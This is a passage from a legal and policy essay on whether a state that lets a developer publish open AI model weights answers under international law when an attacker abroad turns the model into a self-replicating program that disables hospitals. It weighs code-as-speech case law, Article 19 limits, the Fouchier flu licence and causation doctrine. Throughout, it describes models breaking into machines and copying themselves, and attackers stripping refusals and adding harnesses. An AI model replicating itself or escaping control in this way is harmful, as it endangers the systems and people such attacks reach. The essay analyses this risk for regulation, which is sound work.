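State A might also argue that it could not lawfully have stopped the release, because publishing weights is expression and governments may not censor expression. But weights may not count as expression, and even if State A's constitution does protect them, State A may not be able to rely on that protection against another country whose hospitals stopped working. Most of the legal writing on whether weights are expression concerns the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech.

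### Encryption, DVDs and plastic guns

American courts first faced this question over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a professor, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and a computer translates it into object code, the version it runs. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher held that the rules worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme". RCFP's *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, a report by a press-freedom group, quotes her comparison of cryptographers' source code with mathematicians' equations. The court left open whether object code is expression. It later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

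In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court went further. Peter Junger, also a professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects all source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Under this ruling, a court considers what the code can do only when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it.

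*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court reasoned that whether code is speech depends on its audience. Instructions to a computer are never speech, but what a program conveys to an ordinary user sometimes is. Code that one programmer shows another is generally speech, even if it is object code, because a trained person can understand it. The court still upheld the law against distributing the software. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and not burden much more speech than necessary. The law met this test because it targeted what the code made computers do.

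The newest case involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, and the company sued. A federal appeals court ruled against it on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to assume that it always does. Under the ruling, the amendment does not cover code with no expressive purpose or use.

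Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because code, unlike a score, can make something happen without expressing anything. Borrowing from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she noted that kicking people in the shins is an excellent way to teach them about kicking shins, but the First Amendment doesn't give anyone a right to do it. It also doesn't automatically protect people who distribute ransomware. She found a closer parallel in aeronautical charts. Courts treat a chart as a product, because pilots rely on it as they rely on a compass, but they treat a book about mushrooms as expression. To decide whether particular code is speech, a court should look at its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates.

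Commentators disagree about what the ruling means. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, an article on a gun-rights site, reads it as holding that pure code gets no protection. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection. The court never decided whether the gun files were speech. The company's complaint did not explain what the files were or how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to rewrite it.

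Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code with further signs of expressiveness. In September the Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. Edwards points out that a single justice can require a response, so the order is only a weak sign that the Court will take the case.

### Speech, conduct or a tool

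Weights do not fit any of these cases neatly. Like object code, they are unreadable as text, but no programmer wrote them, because the training process set each number.

Some lawyers still see a good case for treating weights as speech. An article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and should therefore count as "pure speech". The government would then face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the narrowest possible restriction. But something made from speech does not necessarily express anything. A spam filter learns from people's emails, and hardly anyone would call it speech.

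Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, starts instead from a model's answers. People read them to learn things and form opinions, and the Supreme Court has long protected the right to receive ideas. In 1965, for example, it struck down a law that made people confirm with the post office that they wanted foreign political propaganda. Barthold adds that developers choose the training data and decide what a model will refuse to say, much as editors do. But in a lawsuit over the suicide of a boy who had talked to a chatbot, which later settled, the judge wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

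Even if Barthold is right about answers, people can read a hosted model's answers without having its weights. A better argument for protecting weights might start from a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. A general ban on open weights could similarly burden speech by restricting the means of producing it. But a model breaking into a server and copying itself is mostly sending commands to computers, the one kind of communication that never counted as speech in *Corley*.

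Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. On that view, posting weights is more like handing out a tool than publishing an article. One could also treat the posting as conduct. People may learn something from a model that breaks into computers, but they could also learn something from watching a burglary, which is still conduct.

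Weights communicate something to a small audience of researchers, who study them to find out how a model works and share them so that others can check a result. Under Krause's test, the same file might be speech when one laboratory sends it to another and a tool when a company posts it for millions of customers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's outputs are not really messages from one human to another, but it does not rule out some constitutional protection for weights.

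The wording of a rule on replication may matter more than whether a court classes weights as speech or as a tool. A law that applies because a model can break into a machine and copy itself targets what the weights do, as the DVD law targeted what the software did, and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. A law that applied because a model criticised the government would be very hard to defend, even if a court regarded weights as a tool.

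### Stopping publication in advance

The form of the restriction also matters. A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops people from publishing something, rather than penalizing them afterward. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, partly because a censor can suppress something before the public knows what is being withheld. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

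Punishing the publisher afterwards works badly for weights, because a fine does not recall the copies. In 1979 a US federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, partly because a mistaken ruling in the magazine's favour could have been irreversible. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed much of the same information. A court might block the release of weights for the same reason, but the order would serve little purpose once somebody else published an equivalent model.

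Courts accept some licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed time. A censor that wanted to ban a film had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. The Court asks less of content-neutral permit systems, such as those for events in public parks, but it still expects clear standards and a way to challenge decisions in court. The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged set neither timetables nor standards.

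Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, although he finds it unclear whether weights are speech. This seems sensible, because the protections would give the system a better chance of surviving if the courts decide that weights are speech, and the government would lose little by making its regulator prompt and predictable even if they decide otherwise. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's hosted models had few such protections. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that licensing might be necessary but calls the order "entirely arbitrary" because it did not follow from formal tests or agreed thresholds.

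### Why a constitution is no excuse abroad

Suppose State A's highest court strikes down a law requiring tests, on the ground that the constitution protects the publication of weights. The government would have to obey the ruling, but State A would still be responsible to State C under international law. In 1932, in a dispute over Polish nationals in Danzig, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state cannot rely on its own constitution against another state to escape its international obligations.

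In 2004 the International Court of Justice told the United States to review the convictions of a group of Mexicans whom the police had not informed of their right to contact their consulate. Four years later, the US Supreme Court held that the judgment was binding internationally but that American courts could not enforce it without legislation. Texas then executed one of the men, José Medellín. Despite the constitutional obstacle, the International Court found that the United States had breached the Court's order to prevent the execution.

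State A could argue more subtly that due diligence requires only reasonable effort, and that a government meets this standard by doing everything its constitution allows. Britain made a similar argument in the *Alabama* arbitration, citing the limits of its own law, and the tribunal rejected it. If constitutional limits lowered the standard, each state could reduce its duty to others by amending its constitution.

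Human-rights treaties are different because they are part of international law and bind at the same level as the duty of prevention. The International Court of Justice said in its Bosnian genocide judgment that a state may act only within the limits of international law, even to prevent genocide. State C therefore cannot hold State A responsible for failing to take a step that would have violated the developer's or the public's human rights. How much this helps State A depends on which steps would violate those rights.

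### Four measures under Article 19

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share "information and ideas of all kinds", across borders and through any medium. This protection is broader than that in American case law on code, and it probably covers a file of weights. The right belongs to individuals, so a company that develops a model could not claim it, but the company's researchers and people who want to download the model could.

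Governments may restrict the right if the restriction has a basis in law, serves one of the aims listed in the article, and is necessary and proportionate. Suppose State A's legislature is considering four measures for level 3 models, which can break into a weakly protected machine and copy themselves onto it.

| Measure | Effect on the developer | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | It may not publish the weights | Permanent |
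| Licence | It may not publish until an official approves | Until approval, which may never come |
| Delay for testing | It may not publish while the regulator tests the model | A fixed period, such as 30 days |
| Duty to notify | It must send the regulator its test results before it publishes | None, once it has sent them |

**Legality.** In a 2011 comment on Article 19, the UN Human Rights Committee said that a law must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids and must not give officials unlimited discretion. A law against publishing "dangerous AI" would fail. New Jersey's gun-file law is a better model. Krause held that it gave fair notice because it covered a narrow class of files, defined by what they could do. A law on weights would need more detail, because the same model may be able to replicate itself with one harness but not another. The legislature or regulator would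 have to specify the test, including the harness, the target machine, the minimum success rate, and whether testers remove the model's refusals first. A licence is the hardest of the four to write well, since it also needs criteria and a deadline for the official's decision.

**Legitimate aim.** A restriction must pursue one of the listed aims, which are the rights of others, national security, public order, public health and morals. Preventing attacks on hospitals easily qualifies. The "rights of others" are not limited to those of a state's own residents, so State A could rely on this aim to protect patients in State C. Protecting national companies from foreign competitors is not on the list, so an export control on weights would fail at this stage if that was its real purpose, even if it also made replicators less likely.

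The four measures differ mainly in whether they are necessary and proportionate. The Committee expects a restriction to achieve its aim, to be the least intrusive one that would, and to limit expression no more than the protected interest justifies. The government must also show a specific threat with a direct and immediate connection to the expression.

A ban would be hard to justify on nearly all of these points. In State A's case, the connection between the release and the harm depended on a stranger who modified the model and launched it seven months later. If an equivalent model was already public, a ban would also have achieved very little. The European Court of Human Rights considered a comparable problem in 1991, under the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain had obtained court orders to stop newspapers from printing extracts from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's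 memoirs. The Court accepted the orders for the period before the book came out in the United States, but not afterwards. By the same reasoning, State A could justify a ban much more easily for the first open-weight model able to survive against active defenders than for the fifth model able to copy itself onto an unprotected server. A ban would also be easier to justify because the developer could still publish its research and offer the model as a hosted service.

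Refusing a licence effectively bans that particular model, so the regulator would need the same sort of evidence for each refusal as for a ban. The European Court does not forbid prior restraints but examines them very closely. The American Convention on Human Rights, which binds most Latin American countries, forbids prior censorship almost entirely. In those countries, a duty to notify would be legally safer than a licence requirement.

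A short delay for testing is much easier to defend. A few weeks' delay can make a news story worthless, but a model released a month late will still do most of what people want from it. The tests also produce the evidence the state would need to justify a ban or a refusal. A slow regulator could turn the delay into a ban, so the developer should be free to publish if the regulator misses its deadline and has not obtained a court order.

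The duty to notify restricts expression very little. A legislature would have to exempt hobbyists who post slightly modified models and protect the developer's trade secrets, but Article 19 would hardly prevent a government from asking a large company for test results it already has. This seriously weakens State A's defence, because State C's best complaint is that the regulator never asked for the developer's results.

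### A licence for a bird-flu paper

The Netherlands once required a scientist to get a licence to publish. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it passed between ferrets through the air. Five mutations were enough to do this, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Ferrets are the best laboratory stand-in for humans in flu research, and H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it.

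An American advisory board first wanted some of the methods left out of the paper, fearing that terrorists might use them, but later changed its mind. Many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper but had no law designed for that. The only tool they could find was the European Union's export controls on items that could help make weapons, and those controls exempt basic research. They told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before the American journal *Science* could publish the paper. A presentation published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), records that he applied under protest and that scientists called the requirement censorship. He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a licence. The government granted it on 27 April 2012, according to Medical Xpress' *Dutch okays mutant bird flu study's publication* (2012).

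Erasmus then sued to overturn the requirement. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, citing a UN Security Council resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies would need a permit in future. But in 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had received its licence and no longer had a reason to sue.

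The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or applied, or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher who read the judgments, told Arms Control Law that people generally assumed the licence requirement still applied. He said anyone who objected should go to court before applying for a licence.

The case shows that a democratic government can require permission for a publication that cannot be undone, but not that human-rights law allows it to. The appeal also exposed a weakness in licensing. If a regulator makes scientists wait but eventually approves every application, courts may never examine whether it had the right to make them apply. A law that requires permission to release weights should let developers challenge that requirement itself.

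A licence requirement should be easier to justify for weights than for Fouchier's paper. The paper explained a discovery to other people, which is a very clear case of expression. A reader who wanted to misuse it also needed a laboratory and considerable skill, while someone who downloads a capable model needs a rented processor and a good harness. But an engineered flu pandemic could kill far more people than a replicator is likely to, so the Dutch government had a stronger reason to require a licence.

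### The right to science

Researchers who want open weights can also rely on Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom that research needs. A ban on publishing weights would affect both, because open models are a product of research and are used in further research.

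States may limit this right too, but only by law and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the covenant said that precaution should not prevent beneficial science, but that states should still address risks to health and the environment. This guidance fits a period of testing better than a permanent ban or no rule. The right could also count in State C's favour, since patients in its hospitals have an interest in safe technology.

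The two covenants do not bind the main open-weight countries equally. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights. China has ratified only the second, and France has ratified both.

### Dissidents and narrow rules

In November 2026 Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, made a democratic case for open models in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy. He gives the example of a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her questions, and a government may later demand them or a spy may steal them. She can keep her questions private by downloading an open-weight model and running it on her own computer. She also doesn't need a credit card from an acceptable bank, which many people under authoritarian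 governments lack. Gladstein says activists have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when a government cuts off the internet.

Privacy is a further argument for open release, beyond the usual ones about prices and competition. Privacy from the state is close to the core of what freedom of expression protects, and a hosted service cannot fully provide it. A government that proposed hosting as the less restrictive alternative to open release would have to admit that hosting is a poor substitute for the people who most need protection.

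One reply is that a narrow rule would restrict very few models. Most of the models on Hugging Face cannot break into computer systems, and planning a protest or editing an investigative report doesn't require a model that can. A dissident could also keep using any model already released, since no government can recall it.

That reply is good for now but may weaken as models improve, because a rule that covers a tiny fraction of all models could come to cover most of the ones worth having. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists want. The more capable models that can run them also have many of the skills needed for self-replication. Qwen3.6-27B has already reached level 3, and a model of that size can run on a laptop.

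A ban at level 3 would therefore harm Gladstein's activists more each year, while a 30-day test would make them wait a month for each new model. Even a test could be abused in a country where the regulator answers to the government that dissidents are protesting against. That government could call any useful model dangerous and never finish testing it, which is a good reason to insist on published criteria and a right to publish once the deadline passes.

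## Can the releasing state answer for harm caused later by others?

State A's regulator never asked for the developer's test results, and neither rival models nor freedom of expression is a good excuse for that. But a stranger in State B, not State A, attacked the hospitals, seven months after the developer published the weights. To get compensation, State C has to connect the regulator's inaction to the attack.

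### From the upload to the hospitals

The connection runs through at least six steps:

| Step | Who made a free choice | What State C may struggle to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | The developer, and the regulator that let it | What a review would have found, and whether State A would have acted on it |
| A website hosts them | The site's managers, who may never have examined the model | Which copy the attacker downloaded |
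| Someone modifies the model | The modifier, who may have had a harmless purpose | Who did it, and how much it added to the model's abilities |
| Someone launches the replicator | The attacker | Who and where the attacker was |
| It spreads through other people's computers | Nobody, though some owners neglected known flaws | Its route, if owners have wiped their machines |
| Hospital computers fail | Nobody, though managers chose how well to protect them | Which deaths the failure caused |

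In the case of States A, B and C, one person downloaded, modified and launched the model. In reality, three people could easily be involved. A researcher might strip out a model's refusals in order to study them, somebody else might build a harness for legitimate security testing, and the attacker might only combine the modified model with the harness.

State C would also have to show that the replicator descended from State A's model and not from a similar one. If investigators recover the weights from an infected machine, they can compare them with those of published models. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a close match would be strong evidence. But a hospital's computers may hold no weights, like the weaker machines in the Toronto experiment. A replicator may also change models as it spreads, much as some agents in Palisade's tests ran on Anthropic's or OpenAI's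 models but installed Alibaba's. And if the attacker trained a different model on the answers of State A's model, comparing the weights would probably not reveal the connection.

Courts can make some allowance for missing evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely on inference because Albania controlled the waters where the proof lay. State C could ask to do the same for evidence in the regulator's files. That would not help with evidence on the attacker's computer, which is in State B and may never be found.

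State C could receive less money because of its hospitals' own choices. Under Article 39 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a court takes account of the injured state's negligence when it sets reparation for the damage. If State C's public hospitals had ignored a security fix for months, State A would certainly cite that as negligence.

### What State A knew and when it broke the law

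A court would decide separately whether State A broke the law and whether its failure caused the damage. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice explained that a state is responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes harm. Causation matters when an injured state claims reparation, such as payment for State C's hospitals.

Whether State A breached its duty depends on what it knew, or should have known, when it let the developer publish. The Genocide judgment helps State C because the Court held that a duty to prevent begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Serbia could breach this duty without its leaders being certain that a massacre would follow or foreseeing its scale. An accomplice has to know what the perpetrators intend, but a state can fail in its duty to prevent a crime without knowing that. State A therefore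 can't defend itself by saying it had never heard of the stranger in State B.

In paragraph 431 of the judgment, however, the Court added that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. It relied on Article 14(3) of the Commission's articles, under which a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. So if the developer published in July 2026, a court following paragraph 431 would judge State A's care by the evidence available then but date the breach to February 2027, when the hospitals failed. Two equally careless governments could end up in different legal positions because an attacker happened to choose one developer's model.

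Environmental cases suggest a different answer, at least for the duty to assess risks. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had breached this duty by building a road beside a border river without first assessing its effects, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm. The Court treated the duty to assess as separate from the duty to prevent harm. Brunnée argues in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that the Court's 2025 opinion removed most of this separation. On Brunnée's reading, a breach of the duty of prevention does not require harm, so a state could commit one by failing to assess a climate risk.

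The two positions may be compatible. Article 14(3) deals with duties to prevent a particular event, such as a genocide, while the environmental duty is largely about managing a risk. A duty to take care over publishing weights looks more like the environmental duty, since nobody can identify the event in advance. But a court would first have to accept that the duty of prevention covers publication. According to Columbia Law School, the Court treats due diligence as a standard for carrying out another obligation, not as an obligation in itself. If no such obligation covers weights, a regulator's failure to examine a model would be careless but would not breach international law.

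The disagreement makes little practical difference to State C, because its hospitals did fail. It matters more to governments worried about a release that has not yet hurt anyone. If Brunnée is right and the duty covers weights, they could complain at once. The Court also held in 2025 that states owe their climate duties to the whole international community, so even an uninjured state may demand that a breach stop, though it can't claim compensation for itself. Brunnée thinks the same must be true of all duties to prevent harm, but so far the Court has said it only about the environment. It is also not obvious what stopping the breach would mean for weights. State A could start reviewing new models and promise to continue, but it could not recall the one already released.

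### Would a review have prevented the attack?

State C can prove a failure to assess more easily than any other breach, but it may be the hardest breach to connect with the damage. State C has to show what would have happened if the regulator had done the assessment, and the regulator might still have approved the release.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review had an 80% chance of revealing the danger, that State A would then have had a 50% chance of blocking the release, and that without this model the attacker would have had a 40% chance of giving up. The chance that a review would have prevented the attack is then

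0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16%.

Some national courts award claimants compensation for losing a chance of this kind, but the International Court of Justice awarded Bosnia none in the Genocide case. *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* (Gattini, 2007) examines how the Court could find a breach but deny any causal link with the losses at Srebrenica. At 16%, State C would almost certainly get the same result as Bosnia.

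Better evidence could change the numbers a lot. The 50% would rise if State A's regulator had refused similar models before, and the 40% would rise if messages on the attacker's computer showed several failed attempts with other models. State C would do well to look for such evidence before it argues about legal theory.

### Does the attacker's crime break the chain?

State A cannot rebut the breach by arguing that somebody else's free and criminal act broke the causal link between its own failure and the harm. In the Tehran embassy case, militants chose to seize the embassy, and Iran was still responsible for not protecting it.

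A state can also owe compensation for harm that someone else caused. The International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay the whole of Britain's claim, about £844,000, for the ships and sailors lost in the Corfu Channel, although it never established that Albania had laid the mines. A warning would very probably have kept the ships out of the minefield. The Court awarded Bosnia no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the killing at Srebrenica, mainly because nobody could say whether Serbian pressure would have stopped it. State C's position is closer to Bosnia's than to Britain's, for the reasons in the calculation above.

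The law of state responsibility has no single test for how remote a harm may be. The Commission's commentary refers to directness, foreseeability, and whether the harm is of the kind that the rule exists to prevent. The last criterion favours State C, because a government tests a model for replication mainly because somebody might misuse it. If misuse always broke the chain of causation, a state could neglect those tests and never be responsible for the resulting harm.

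Two English cases show how foreseeability affects a company's liability for harm caused by others. In the first, a company kept diesel in a tank whose outlet tap had no lock, and an unknown person opened the tap, letting the oil run into a river. The House of Lords held that the company had caused the pollution, because such interference is an ordinary occurrence and only something extraordinary would have broken the causal link. In the second, reported by Estates Gazette, a company had supplied a church with a fire extinguisher, which vandals let off seven years later. The court accepted that this was foreseeable but considered it a mere possibility, and did not hold the company liable for what the vandals chose to do.

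The cases are not fully comparable, since the first was a prosecution under a pollution statute and the second a claim for damages. But the right question about State A is still how ordinary the attacker's conduct was. People routinely strip the safeguards from published models, but nobody is known to have launched a replicator, so a court looking back at July 2026 could reasonably call this attack extraordinary. It could hardly say the same of a second attack, so the first serious incident would make every later release legally riskier, even if the models were no more capable.

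The time between the release and the harm matters less than what people could have done in that time to prevent the harm. Seven months is much shorter than seven years, but if State C learned in the first month that the model could replicate and left its hospitals unprotected, the link between State A and the harm would be weaker than if nobody had been told.

### Fuel that other people burn

Courts have examined later harm by other people most closely in cases about oil. In *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that a council had unlawfully approved an oil project because it had assessed only the emissions from the site, about 141,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The law also required the council to assess the emissions from burning the oil, about 10.6 million tonnes.

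The majority reasoned that the harm was inevitable. If the company extracted the oil, someone would refine and burn it, and the council could easily estimate the emissions. The majority contrasted oil with steel, which has so many possible uses, including cars and aircraft, that a planner might reasonably decide that nobody can estimate the emissions from its eventual use. A general-purpose model is much more like steel than oil. Most people who download one use it to write code or summarise documents, and a planner could not predict whether anyone would launch a replicator.

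Still, the steel example only partly helps State A. The British rules, which came from a European directive, cover only the "likely" effects of a project. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention also cover a low probability of disaster, so an effect too uncertain for a British planner to consider might still need assessment under the articles. State A's regulator would also have had something more specific to examine than steel, namely a test in which the model copied itself on instruction.

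Lord Sales, who dissented, thought that central government should use national policy to deal with emissions from burning the oil, and that a local council should not try to. Even if he was right about Surrey, that objection would not help State A, because its regulator was a national body of the kind he thought should deal with such wider effects.

In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, decided in October 2025, the European Court of Human Rights considered exploration, an earlier stage of oil production. Environmental groups and individuals complained that Norway had licensed exploration in the Barents Sea without properly assessing the climate effects. Under the Court's *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025), a state making such a decision must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive assessment, in good faith and based on the best available science. But the Court found that Norway had not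 violated the right to respect for private and family life. *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) reports that the finding was unanimous and that the Court also rejected complaints about discrimination and climate anxiety.

Norway won largely because exploration was not the last stage. ArentFox Schiff's *ECHR Climate Decision*, a law firm's commentary, explains that companies needed a further assessment before they could extract anything, and that this had to include emissions from oil and gas burned abroad. The Court therefore saw no structural deficiency in the system. A state that lets a developer train a powerful model without review could make the same argument if it reviews the model before publication. This argument is not open to State A because publication was its last chance to review the model.

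A promise to assess harm later is also useful only if the later assessment is adequate. Norwegian judges invalidated the approvals of three North Sea developments for leaving those emissions out.

*Finch* and *Greenpeace Nordic* concern what a government must find out before it decides, and neither court ordered anyone to pay for damage. The cases support the claim that State A should have looked beyond the developer's own conduct, but they don't show that State A caused the attack.

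### Sharing the blame among states

In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that an injured state has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage, but it called this standard flexible. The Court rejected both some governments' argument that climate damage could never be traced to one state and others' argument that courts should presume the link. A state also can't escape reparation just because other causes contributed to the damage.

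The Court divided the problem into two steps, which State C could adapt. A claimant first shows that climate change caused a particular flood or drought, and then how far a particular state is to blame for the damage. State C might find the first step fairly easy, since investigators can often tell which program disabled a computer. The second step is harder than in a climate case in one respect. Every country's emissions add to global warming, so scientists can estimate each country's share. But a replicator may descend from only one model, and State A's release contributed to the damage only if that model came from State A.

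Suppose investigators can narrow the source to two models, one published in State A and one in State D, and both governments were careless. A California court faced a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), after two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun had fired it, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could prove the pellet was not his. State C, the injured state, would want the same rule, but the International Court of Justice has held that causation cannot be presumed. State C might well lose against both states even if it is certain that one of them was involved.

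An attacker might also combine two models, perhaps using State A's to break into machines and State D's to plan the attack. Both releases would then have contributed, and the Court has accepted that it can divide responsibility for an injury among several actors. State D could not avoid the duty by showing that its model was harmless alone. Foster points out that the Court applied the duty of prevention even to activities that are insignificant in isolation, although the Court was discussing emissions, which add up in a way that models often do not.

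Under Article 47 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility, when several states commit the same wrongful act, the injured state may hold each of them responsible but can't recover more than its total loss. This would apply if States A and D ran a joint regulator that approved the model without properly checking it. It does not apply directly to States A and B, because they did different things. State A failed to check a model before publication, and State B, if it was at fault at all, failed to stop an attack from its territory. In such cases the Commission judges each state by its own conduct and obligations.

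State B may have a good defence if the attacker worked from a rented server for one afternoon, because even an attentive government might have noticed nothing. Its defence would be weaker if a cloud provider had reported the replicator and the police had ignored the report for a week. The same applies to any other country through which the replicator spread. State C could then have strong claims against several governments that had nothing to do with the model's release, and it would not have to sue State A first.

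### Should responsibility follow present control?

Some would go further and hold only those governments responsible, because they think a state should answer for what it can still stop. By February 2027 State A could do very little about the weights, while State B could arrest the attacker and other states could disconnect infected machines. Holding them responsible would encourage them to act quickly. It would also spare State A from answering indefinitely for every use of a file that millions may have copied.

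International law gives this view some support. Most government statements on due diligence in cyberspace concern attacks in progress. A state's control over territory can also affect who must prove causation. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for damage during a war. Because Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri, the Court required it to prove that its failures as occupier had not caused a given injury there. State A never had comparable power over State B.

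But a rule based only on present control would reward states for giving it up. When a developer hosts a dangerous model, the state where it is based can still intervene, and so remains answerable if an attacker misuses the model. If the developer published the same model instead, the state's responsibility would end with the upload, even though publication can't be reversed and increases the risk to other countries. State A also had control before publication, and its regulator chose not to use it.

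The idea is better used to divide the duties by time. Before publication, the releasing state bears most of the responsibility, because only it can require a test. Afterwards, responsibility shifts towards the states where people run the model, and the releasing state has more modest duties, such as warning others and removing copies from websites on its territory. As years pass and every government learns what the model can do, the case for blaming the releasing state for a new attack weakens.

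### Claims against the developer

State C's patients and hospitals might do better to sue the developer in a national court, where they would not have to prove that any government was at fault. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving a model away should not by itself exempt its developer from liability. Choi compares the assumption that it does to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits over harm they caused. Giving code to the public may be generous and useful, but Choi sees no reason for this to remove the ordinary duty to take care.

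The argument applies quite well to State A, but it does not help establish causation. A hospital suing the developer would still have to explain why the developer should be liable for a stranger's crime, and would face much the same dispute about fire extinguishers and unlocked taps.

State A could make such claims easier. In 2006 the International Law Commission adopted principles on allocating losses from hazardous activities. They recommend that states make operators liable for cross-border damage without proof of fault and require operators to carry insurance or other financial security. The principles are not binding, and they have the same "physical consequences" limit as the 2001 articles. But a government that wants open release to continue could adopt the same arrangement for the most capable models. Insurers would then probably ask for the replication tests that the regulator did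 not request.
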